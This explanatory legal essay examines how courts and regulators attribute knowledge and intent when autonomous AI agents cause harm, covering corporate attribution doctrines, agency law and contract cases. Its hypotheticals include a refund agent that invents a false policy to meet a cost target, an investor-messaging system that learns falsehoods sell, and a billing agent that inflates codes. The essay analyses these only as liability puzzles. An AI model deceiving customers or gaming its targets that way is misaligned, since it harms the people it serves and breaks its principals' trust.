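# Attributing Knowledge and Intent to Autonomous AI Agents in Law and Regulation

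## What do knowledge, recklessness and intent mean in law, and why are they hard to find when an AI agent acts?

Many laws apply only to someone who knew, intended or recklessly ignored something. For example, a seller who repeats a false claim commits fraud if they know it is false, but not if they believe it in good faith. Legislators and judges developed these rules for people and later extended them to companies. AI agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages, trading or running code with little step-by-step human direction. They now do things that would be fraud or theft if a person did them knowingly, and often no person chose the particular act. Courts and regulators then have to decide whose state of mind counts.

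The usual candidates for liability are the developer (the company that builds the model or agent), the deployer (the organisation that puts it into use) and the user (the person who gives it a task). In law, attribution means that a rule treats the act or state of mind of one person or thing as belonging to another. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, uses the term "liability gaps" for cases where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable for it. Whether a gap exists depends on which state of mind the law requires.

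### Four levels of fault

Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, or mens rea, as well as a forbidden act. American statutes used to describe this state of mind with words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, proposed four defined terms instead in its *Model Penal Code*. The Code is only a template for legislatures, but it has influenced the culpability provisions of twenty-five states, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022).

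A driver who hits a pedestrian acts purposely if hitting the pedestrian was the driver's "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States* (2021), Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of someone who steers straight at a hated neighbour. The driver acts knowingly if aware that the collision is "practically certain", like Kagan's getaway driver who sees a person in the road and drives on anyway, despite preferring a clear road.

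The reckless driver "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so must be a gross departure from a law-abiding person's behaviour. The dissenters in the same U.S. Supreme Court case gave the example of a man who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and runs over a child he had no wish to hurt. The negligent driver doesn't notice the risk but should have, for example because he is fiddling with the radio while passing a school. Under the Code that failure must also be gross, whereas an ordinary civil claim for negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care.

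The difference between recklessness and negligence matters a great deal, even though they look close on this scale. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that the defendant was aware of the risk. Proving negligence doesn't require this, because the jury compares the defendant with a reasonable person.

The Code requires the prosecutor to prove a state of mind for each material element of an offence. A defendant may know that a statement went out, for example, without knowing that it was false. Proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If the definition of an offence names no state of mind, recklessness is the minimum. A mistake of fact is a defence when it means that the defendant lacked the required state of mind, but ignorance of the law usually isn't a defence.

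Someone can foresee a result without wanting it, and so have knowledge without purpose. Wanting the result is direct intent. The getaway driver only foresees a near-certain result, which counts as knowledge "whatever his affirmative desire", as Kagan put it in a passage quoted in the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021). English criminal lawyers call this oblique intent, and an English jury may find intent from it. American law distinguishes purpose from knowledge for some offences, mainly helping with someone else's crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, gives the usual test for aiding and abetting as an intentional act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. A supplier who merely knows about a customer's crime is generally not guilty of aiding and abetting it.

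In fraud and securities cases, lawyers call the required state of mind scienter, which means knowledge, intent or, in many courts, recklessness. The nearest English equivalent is the state of mind for the tort of deceit. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose legal statements do not bind courts, addressed deceit by AI in a July 2026 statement. According to the summary in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a person is liable for an AI-generated falsehood if they knew enough about the "parameters" of the representation and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about whether it was true. The word "parameters" presumably covers someone who sets up a system to tell a certain kind of lie but never sees the wording.

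### How courts find knowledge that nobody admits

Knowledge can be actual or constructive. A person who is aware of a fact has actual knowledge of it. Courts impute constructive knowledge to someone who failed to learn what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. Which of the two a statute requires can determine whether a claim is too late, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). Christopher Sulyma, a former Intel employee, sued over how Intel's committee had invested his retirement savings. His suit was too late if he had had "actual knowledge" of the investments more than three years earlier. Intel had sent him disclosures, and its records showed many visits to the website that hosted them, but he testified that he did not remember reading them. The justices held unanimously that a person doesn't necessarily have actual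 knowledge of the contents of a document he received but never read.

That ruling concerned one pension statute, and under many other laws it is enough that the defendant "should have known". Still, a company could be in a similar position if it stores every message its AI agent sends but employs nobody to read them.

Deliberate ignorance is different. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), also on FindLaw, a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha had bought a French company's deep fryer, copied everything except the cosmetic features, and sold the copies to Sunbeam, an American competitor of the French company, which resold them under its own trademarks. The French company held a US patent. Pentalpha said it hadn't known. The Supreme Court held that the claim required knowledge, and that wilful blindness would do in its place if two things were true:

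1. the defendant subjectively believed there was a high probability that the fact existed;
2. the defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had accepted something weaker, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The justices rejected that test, since a reckless person also knows of a risk and carries on. They upheld the verdict anyway because of what Pentalpha had done. It copied a fryer made for sale abroad, aware that it would carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents and did not mention that the design was a copy. (The *Model Penal Code* has a looser rule: awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge, with no act of avoidance, unless the person actually believes the fact does not exist.)

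No one in that case admitted to a belief about patents, so the jury inferred one from what the defendant bought and did not disclose. Courts normally infer beliefs this way. Gervais and Nay go further in *The Phantom Agent*, describing intent in law as a tool for allocating responsibility, which courts routinely infer or impute and have never treated as a report on someone's inner life. Their description fits contract law well. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking lost because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. The description is less accurate for criminal law, where jurors also infer intent from circumstances but are supposed to be inferring a fact about the defendant. A defendant who persuades them that he lacked the required intent is acquitted.

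Just Security compares two prosecutions that suggest how much evidence it takes to infer recklessness. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. There had been about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings, and she had admitted that she could not control the animals. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and in 2007 the California Supreme Court said that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering life. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

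### Three kinds of liability, three kinds of proceeding

All of the above concerns fault-based liability, where people answer for their own intentional, reckless or careless wrongs. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them. An employer who chose, trained and supervised a clerk impeccably may still have to pay for the clerk's fraud on a customer, but the clerk must have committed a wrong. Under strict liability, the claimant must prove the harm, and usually a defect or a breach of some rule, but not that anyone was at fault. Defective products are the familiar civil example. Criminal law makes limited use of strict liability. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, which follows the Code's four levels, allows a person to be guilty of a minor "violation" with no culpable state of mind.

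The same conduct can lead to criminal, civil or regulatory proceedings. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt before it can punish. In a civil case, a person or company sues, usually for money, and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil claims, such as deceit, also require proof of a state of mind. In regulatory proceedings, an agency that oversees a market or industry investigates and seeks fines, corrective orders or the loss of a licence. Agencies usually work to the civil standard of proof, and many of the rules they enforce do not mention intent.

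### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent on a model from an outside developer. A manager instructs the agent to cut refund costs by a fifth this quarter. The manager has lawful savings in mind, such as offering an exchange first. Within days, the agent is telling customers with faulty kettles that the shop never refunds opened electrical goods. The shop has no such policy, and the customers have a legal right to their money. Nobody at the retailer reads the chats. Some of the customers give up, and refund costs fall.

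If a human clerk had made up the policy, this would be an easy case. The clerk would have lied to customers to keep their money, and the retailer would be vicariously liable for the lie. Because an AI agent made up the policy, it is much harder to say who lied.

The developer knew that language models sometimes state falsehoods convincingly, and that a system optimising for a target may reach it in ways nobody wanted. The Law Commission's short introduction to AI describes both problems, so no developer can claim to be surprised by them. But the developer did not know about the kettles or the manager's instruction. It knew only of a rate of failure across millions of conversations. It may have been practically certain that some customer would be told a falsehood, but it is doubtful that this amounts to knowing about these particular cases. Similarly, the builders of a long tunnel can be nearly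 sure that someone will die during construction, but prosecutors do not ordinarily treat them as having killed knowingly. Just Security expects developers to risk criminal liability only if they receive repeated, credible warnings of a specific, serious harm and refuse to adopt feasible safeguards.

The deployer is a company, and courts need special rules to decide which people's knowledge counts as the company's. This paragraph assumes that they look to what the staff know. The Law Commission discusses a similar case in which a company lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false statements sell better, and sends them without any human checking them. Under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012, the prosecution would have to show that the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. The company knew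 that its system was making statements, but didn't know about any particular one. To be reckless, it must have been aware of the risk and taken it unreasonably, and the Law Commission thinks this may also be hard to prove if the risk seemed remote. If the prosecution can't prove either, no crime has occurred, even though investors lost money because of the false statements.

That worry depends on the company having thought the risk remote. In 2026, a retailer that tells a customer-service agent to cut refunds would struggle to claim that it had never considered the possibility of a false refusal. It could more plausibly say that it had tested the agent, found few errors, and judged the remaining risk worth taking. This might be true, and a court could check it against the test records.

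The employee who wrote the instruction wanted lower costs and did not want anyone cheated, so they had no purpose to deceive. They also lacked knowledge, because refund costs can fall for many honest reasons and a false policy was far from practically certain. But if the manager had seen the agent refuse valid claims in a trial run and launched it anyway, that looks reckless. If a colleague forwarded ten complaints quoting the same strange policy and the manager replied "don't send me transcripts", both parts of the *Global-Tech* test could be met. A manager who did neither of these things and just never opened the logs is probably negligent at most.

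The agent itself produced the false policy, and its logs may contain text that reads like a plan to put customers off. But it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Scholars also disagree about whether a court could treat it as knowing or intending anything. Gervais and Nay would allow this for some legal purposes, while Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom they cite, regard AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions.

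The difficulty is partly technical. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the UK taskforce's draft statement identified unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited control as the features that make AI difficult for the law. Unpredictability makes it harder to prove that anyone foresaw the act, and opacity makes it hard to reconstruct afterwards why it happened. But the refund case would be difficult even with a fairly predictable model, because the relevant facts are split between the developer and the manager. The developer knows how the model tends to behave under pressure but not what the retailer asked it to do, while the manager knows the instruction but perhaps very little about models.

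A court or legislature can look harder for a human state of mind in the test results, the complaints and the decision to deploy. This approach keeps the existing definitions and works when somebody did see the risk. The court or legislature can also attribute a state of mind to the company, by combining what different employees knew or by treating the agent's act as the company's own and asking what a person who did it would have intended.

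The law can also stop requiring a mental state. Just Security describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness but not knowledge of the error. Negligence is easier to establish against an AI deployer than knowledge is, since the harm need only be of a foreseeable kind. The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. Such harm is foreseeable whenever a robot shares a room with a child, but if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they have breached no duty and the family recovers nothing in negligence. Strict liability would compensate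 the family, but it would also make a company that had tested its robot for years liable on the same terms as one that had done no testing.

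## How does the law decide what a company knew or intended?

The retailer in the refund case is a company, so it has no mind for a court to examine. Courts instead treat the acts and thoughts of certain people as the company's. American courts will accept almost any employee, while English law looks to senior managers. Some Australian judges have begun to infer a company's intentions from the way it runs its business. Most of these methods assume that a person did the wrongful act, which is not true when an AI agent did it.

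### American courts: any employee will do

The main American method is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". The Supreme Court accepted it for crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's assistant traffic manager had paid sugar refiners illegal rebates on their freight. A federal statute made his act the railroad's too, and the railroad objected that this punished innocent shareholders. Corporations by then carried on most of the country's business, and the justices upheld the conviction because they thought exempting corporations from punishment would make the statute useless. Lower courts later applied the same approach to federal crimes in general.

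To convict a company, a prosecutor has to show that an employee or other agent committed the offence with the required state of mind while doing their job, and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be junior, and the company can even have forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to an association promoting the city. His managers had told him not to take part in the boycott of non-contributors, but an appeals court still upheld the company's conviction.

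In the refund case, no employee told the lie, and the manager wanted only lawful savings. Respondeat superior is very harsh on companies whose staff commit crimes, but it doesn't make a company liable when no employee has committed one.

One way round this is to add up what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than that. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but this bank did not report these. The trial judge told jurors that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and should not escape liability by dividing up their knowledge as well. It also let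 the jury infer wilfulness from the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties.

Other courts have refused to establish a company's intent this way. In the 2009 racketeering case against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said that corporate intent "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". A year later, in a case about the contractor SAIC, the same court refused to pool even employees' knowledge under the False Claims Act, the civil statute on false claims for government money. It objected that pooling could make a company liable for fraud when no employee knew that anything was wrong.

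Suppose a tester at the retailer knows the agent sometimes invents policies, a complaints handler knows that customers keep mentioning the same one, and a lawyer knows that buyers of faulty kettles are owed a refund. Together they know that the company is misleading people. That could be enough where the law requires only knowledge and the court follows *Bank of New England*. But fraud also requires an intent to deceive, and combining what three honest employees know does not establish that intent. It also leaves out anything recorded only in the AI agent's logs.

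### English law: the senior people

HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that, under the identification doctrine, English courts traditionally found a company guilty only if someone senior enough to represent its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop advertised cheap washing powder, ran out of the reduced packs and charged a customer full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the manager, who ran one shop among hundreds, was "another person", so his failure was not attributed to Tesco.

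This favoured large companies, because the directors of a multinational may not know what is going on in it, whereas the owner of a five-person firm probably does. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) gives that unfairness as one reason for later reforms.

The Privy Council loosened the doctrine in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand. Meridian's chief investment officer had used funds under the company's management to buy a large stake in a listed company and had hidden this from the board. A statute required buyers to disclose such a stake once they knew they held it. Lord Hoffmann said that the court should ask whose act or knowledge was meant to count as the company's under the particular statute. In this case, it was that of the person with authority to buy the shares, because otherwise a company could avoid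 disclosure by having a board that paid little attention.

*Meridian* is probably the most promising English authority for attributing an AI agent's information to a company. If a fund manager replaced its investment officer with an AI agent that bought the same stake, the market would need the disclosure just as much. A court could hold that the company knew of a holding recorded in its own trading system. But Lord Hoffmann was choosing which person's knowledge to attribute to the company, and a court would have to go further to attribute information held by a program. That step is easier for a fact like a shareholding than for dishonesty.

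Parliament has now bypassed the old test. From 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of economic crimes that its senior managers committed. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which repeals the earlier provisions, has extended this to all offences since 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority", the company commits it too. A senior manager is "an individual" who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. Real influence matters rather than job title, according to Osborne Clarke, and a company can be guilty even if it was the victim of the manager's offence. A company is not guilty under this rule for conduct that takes place wholly abroad if it would not have been guilty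 had it done the same thing itself.

An AI agent that handled every refund for a national retailer might well be running a substantial part of the company's activities, but it could not be a senior manager because it is not an individual. The head of customer service could be one, but commits no offence by giving a lawful instruction. The 2026 Act greatly enlarges the group of people whose crimes are attributed to a company, but it makes no difference when no person has committed a crime.

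### Failing to prevent someone else's fraud

The 2023 Act also created an offence that does not depend on senior people. A large organisation is guilty if an "associated person" commits a listed fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. According to WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026), an organisation is large if it meets two of three thresholds: turnover above £36 million, a balance sheet above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation.

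Liability is strict in that the prosecution does not have to prove the organisation knew about the fraud. It must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that an associated person dishonestly committed the underlying fraud, even if nobody has been prosecuted for it.

WilmerHale gives the example of a finance director who approves an AI-drafted announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The director knows that negotiations are still going on, hopes the news will lift the share price, and expects to blame the software if anyone complains. It would hardly matter that the error began with the AI system. Investigators would look at the director's prompts and whether the director had checked the draft against the contract documents. If the company had trained its directors in the limitations of AI, the director would find it harder to claim that they had trusted the draft.

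In that example a person read the statement before it went out, but nobody read the retailer's. Fraud by false representation requires someone to act dishonestly, knowing that the statement is or might be untrue, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the manager or another member of staff committed the offence. If that fails, the court never considers whether the retailer's procedures were reasonable, even if it had none.

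### Can an AI agent be an "agent"?

Both respondeat superior and the failure-to-prevent offence cover a company's agents as well as its employees, but AI agents are not agents in this legal sense. Agency in law is a relationship between persons, in which one agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, states that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

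*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that its support is thin. The *Restatement* prefaces its remark about instrumentalities with "at present" and cites only one article. Several scholars have argued against the consensus. Matthew Scherer, for example, notes that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and sometimes to disobey. Anthony Bellia objects that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest a continuum, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as the system becomes more autonomous.

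Winning this argument might not help the people whom AI agents harm. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's warning that a principal is not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. A retailer could then argue that it had authorised its AI agent to apply the refund policy, not to make one up. Customers would reply that the agent appeared to have authority, and they would often win. If the AI agent were a tool, the company could not make the retailer's argument at all, because a message sent by a company's software counts as sent by the company. But a tool has no knowledge or intention, so a court could attribute only the AI agent's acts to the company.

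Kolt uses agency law to work out what rules for AI agents might look like, rather than asking courts to apply it to them directly. One part he finds useful is the principal's liability for negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". A similar rule could apply to companies that build, deploy or supervise AI agents. It would fit the retailer that never opened the logs, but it would establish only negligence. Kolt also doubts whether the usual limit to foreseeable harm is right for systems that behave so unpredictably.

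*Mobley v. Workday* may look like an exception. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. He alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in northern California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. She saw no reason to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people, and said that doing so could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action.

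The agent in that ruling is Workday, the company, not its software. The judge was deciding only whether Mobley's claims could go forward, and those that did rested on disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others, whatever anyone intended. *Mobley* therefore supports treating a vendor as its customer's agent when the vendor's system does the customer's job, but it does not help to show what the vendor or its software knew. An AI vendor might similarly be an "associated person" under the British fraud offence because it performs services for its customers, but the prosecution would still have to prove that the vendor committed fraud.

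### A warning that only the AI agent received

Suppose dozens of customers tell the refund agent in the chat that the law entitles them to their money, and no employee reads the messages. If they had told a human clerk, the retailer would have notice. The *Restatement* imputes to a principal what its agent knows or has reason to know, if the information matters to the agent's duties. This applies even if the clerk told no one, unless the clerk was acting against the retailer for the clerk's own ends or someone else's.

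This rule does not extend to instrumentalities. It would also be hard to apply to an AI agent because, as Kolt observes, nobody is sure how to determine what one "knows" or "should know". Its knowledge might be everything customers typed, whatever the system saved after each chat, or only what affected its later answers.

A simpler approach is to treat the AI agent as a letterbox. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that American states use for sales and other commercial dealings, a business receives a notice when it is properly delivered to a place the business presents as the place for such messages. The notice takes effect, at the latest, when it would have reached the right individual if the business had exercised due diligence, which includes having reasonable routines for passing on important information. A retailer that sends all complaints to a chatbot has presented the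 chatbot as the place to complain. On that reasoning, the warnings count as notice to the retailer, and nobody has to decide what the chatbot understood.

Under the letterbox approach, the retailer has notice, but that would probably not be enough under a statute that requires actual knowledge, like the one in *Sulyma*. Courts do not seem to have decided this for AI agents yet, so both conclusions are predictions.

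### Does a corporate crime need a guilty employee?

Nick Peterson and Joel Nolette, lawyers at the American firm Wiley Rein, think that under present law it does. Peterson defends companies against government enforcement, so the conclusion suits his clients, but the argument is serious. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025), they imagine a struggling hospital that gives its billing to an AI agent, with general instructions to maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts choosing inaccurate codes that inflate what the government pays. A person who did this "knowingly and willfully" would be guilty of health care fraud.

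The article, which Mondaq republished, considers each possible defendant. Nobody at the hospital knew about the codes, so the staff were at worst negligent, and due process generally forbids punishing individuals who are not personally to blame. The hospital itself can be guilty only if specific employees had wrongful intent, and none did. A court could treat the AI agent as if it were an employee, but prosecutors would then have to prove the intent of a system whose decisions are mostly opaque. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes for now. They suggest that in the longer run legislatures could lower the state of mind required for some crimes, or extend the doctrine that makes company officers liable without fault for certain food and drug offences.

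This seems largely right as a description of American criminal law. The hospital example makes the gap look wider than it is, though, because it assumes that nobody noticed anything. When a failing hospital's income recovers soon after a new system takes over its billing, a finance director would normally ask why. A director who deliberately avoided asking might be wilfully blind. In a civil case, the False Claims Act also counts reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. The argument is stronger for an AI agent whose wrongs are small and scattered across thousands of transactions, because honest managers could miss them. The other example is a trading agent that breaks a market-manipulation rule because its training material predates the rule. It adds little, since ignorance of the law would not usually excuse a human trader either.

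Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, identified the same gap some years earlier and wants to close it. In NYU's *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, he predicted that automation would "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability", because the law equates a company's misconduct with its employees'. "Most" is too strong for civil liability, since companies can still face negligence and strict liability claims, but the prediction fairly describes the effect of the methods above on offences that require a state of mind.

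Diamantis takes his solution from the philosophy of mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with a failing memory who always relies on his notebook has beliefs that are partly in the notebook. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies this to companies, arguing that an algorithm integral to a company's thinking is part of the company's mind. *Algorithms Acting Badly* adds a practical reason. The law makes companies answer for employees partly because companies benefit from their work and are best placed to correct them, and both are true of corporate algorithms. On this view, Peterson and Nolette are wrong to assume that only employees can think for the hospital, because the billing agent also did some of the hospital's thinking.

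One objection to Diamantis's proposal is that a company could be guilty even if everyone in it had behaved well. That would be harsh but not entirely new, since Hilton was guilty even though its managers had told the purchasing agent not to do what he did. But that case still involved a guilty person, and Diamantis's proposal would also cover cases where there is none.

It is harder to say what the extended mind contains. The notebook example works because a notebook stores facts, much as a company's database does. But if everything in a database is knowledge, a large company knows nearly everything it has ever recorded. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) tries to deal with this by scoring knowledge according to how much effort the company's systems need to retrieve a fact and how often they get it wrong. It then maps the scores on to actual knowledge, constructive knowledge, wilful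 blindness and recklessness. This is a sensible way to rule out facts that a company could find only with enormous effort. But the score would not show whether the billing agent was trying to defraud the government or had simply learned that certain codes get paid. Diamantis's approach can make an algorithm's intention count as the hospital's, but a court still has to find that the algorithm had one, and Peterson and Nolette's objection about opacity applies to that step.

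The theory is also harder to apply when a company does not own its AI agent. Many companies now rent agents from a developer, and one model may be answering customers for thousands of businesses at once. The retailer benefits from the refund agent and controls its instructions, while the developer controls how the model behaves. Diamantis's reasons therefore apply mostly to the retailer, but they do not show how much of the model counts as part of the retailer's mind. A court also could not easily adopt the theory in a criminal case without legislation, since judges are reluctant to extend crimes beyond what the legislature wrote. Section 250 of the British Act would prevent them from doing so because it refers to "an individual".

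### Australia: intention in the system

Australian law comes closest to finding fault in the organisation itself. Under the federal Criminal Code, a court may find that a company authorised or permitted an offence because it had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance". A retailer that paid bonuses for falling refund costs and ignored complaints might fit that description. But the Code has a separate rule for the act itself, which it attributes to the company when an employee, agent or officer performed it. An AI agent may legally be none of these, and a prosecutor would then have to argue that the false refusals were the act of whoever deployed it.

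Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, avoids this difficulty with a theory she calls systems intentionality. Companies have no natural minds, so they act on purpose by adopting systems, which include procedures, practices and increasingly software. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, compares this to following a recipe. Anyone watching a cook follow a cake recipe can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper does it while hoping that the cake will fail. The cook must also know the main steps, since otherwise success would be a matter of luck. If the cook claims to be making a cake and pancakes come out, the cook must prove that there was a mistake. If pancakes come out every time and the cook changes nothing, the claim to be making a cake is no longer believable.

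A court using this approach looks at what the system does in practice, including its default settings, the steps it leaves out and how the company responds when things go wrong. This is an advantage over Diamantis's version, which Bant draws on, because the court does not need to find an intention inside the algorithm.

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia considered a college whose vocational courses the government funded through student loans. The college removed safeguards from its enrolment process, although it knew this risked enrolling people who were unsuitable or did not realise they were enrolling. It claimed and kept about $54 million for such students, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *High Court on unconscionable conduct*. The court held that this was unconscionable conduct under consumer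 law. Justice Michelle Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice James Edelman separately reached a similar position, and held that a corporation's state of mind could be proved without evidence about any responsible individual.

Commentators differ on how many of the seven judges agreed with Gordon's reasoning. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting it. Bant says only that this is arguable, and accepts that the court's endorsement was "partial and constrained". She went further in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, a piece for the general public in Pursuit, where she wrote that the decision extended to wrongdoing through AI. The case involved no AI, and there were people who could be held responsible, including the college's acting chief executive, whom the court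 held liable for being knowingly concerned in the conduct. Lower courts have started to use the theory in other cases. In April 2026 a judge in Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026).

At the retailer, the system would include the model, the instruction to cut refunds, the lack of human review and the failure to act on complaints. In the first week, the company could plausibly say that the false policy was a malfunction, but it would have to prove this, which Bant expects to be difficult even for a single incident. After three months of falling costs and no correction, a court could infer that the retailer meant its agent to turn people away. *Productivity Partners* was a civil case, and in a criminal trial the prosecution would normally have to disprove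 the mistake beyond reasonable doubt.

The theory also fits software with fixed steps better than it fits AI agents. A court can see what the steps in a college's enrolment procedure are for. Bant writes that "code has no autonomy in decision-making", which is hard to reconcile with an AI agent that receives a target and finds its own way to reach it. Such an agent has no fixed steps for a court to compare with the result. Bant says that a court should describe a system at the level of generality that suits the legal issue, but for an AI agent that choice may decide the case. If the court describes the system as "an agent that reduces refunds by whatever means work", the lie about kettles is the system operating as designed, but if it describes the system as "an agent that applies the shop's refund policy", the same lie is a breakdown.

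## Whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract?

Contract law seldom depends on what a company was thinking. Courts look for objective assent, meaning what one side's words and conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable person on the other side. That is why the farmer in *Lucy v. Zehmer* had to sell even though he said he was joking. A company can give this assent through a machine as well as through a person. When a driver puts money into a ticket machine at a car park, the driver has a contract with the car park's owner, although nobody working for the owner knows the driver exists. In *Software Solutions Partners* (2007), an English judge took the same view of insurance policies that a program issued using the insurers' pre-set criteria, and held that the policies bound the insurers even before the insurers knew about them.

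The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has enacted, defines a program that acts without human review as an "electronic agent". Under the Act, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read the resulting terms. According to the official comments, the program is a tool of whoever uses it, despite its name, and the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and write their own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition when that happened. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

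The uniform act provides a remedy for some mistakes regardless of what anyone knew. An individual who makes a slip when dealing with a company's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the slip promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. But this rule protects only individuals dealing with programs. When two programs trade with each other and one side claims the deal was a mistake, a court may have to decide what the other side knew.

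### *Quoine v B2C2*

That happened in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its principal market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can find a price. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed its own orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin. It raised no alarm because its error notifications were off.

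Over the next six days, the number of remaining orders fell. By the night of 19 April there were so few that the platform miscalculated the finances of two customers who had borrowed Ethereum to trade with. It flagged them as possibly unable to repay and automatically began buying Ethereum for them at the best price on offer.

The best price on offer soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of that software, had added a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ethereum so that the software would keep running if there were no orders to read. Thirteen trades went through at roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 Bitcoin, and B2C2 received some 3,092 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin. The platform did not check whether its customers could pay, and one of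 them, Pulsar, sold about 3,000 Bitcoin when it owned only 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". In a risk statement elsewhere on its website, Quoine said it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but it had never told users that this statement changed their contract, and the judges held that it did not. The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019), which tried the case, thought the terms left traders to guard against the risks of algorithmic trading. Its judge wrote that the rule in an unregulated field was "caveat omnes", or let everyone beware.

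That left unilateral mistake, a defence that depends on what the other side knew. Suppose a dealer means to quote a price per piece but writes "per pound". If the buyer notices the mistake and accepts anyway, there is no contract. In Singapore, the buyer must actually have known that the seller was mistaken about a term, and wilful blindness counts as knowing. If the buyer only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if the buyer also acted unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until morning, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine, and at what time.

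### The majority's answer: ask the programmer

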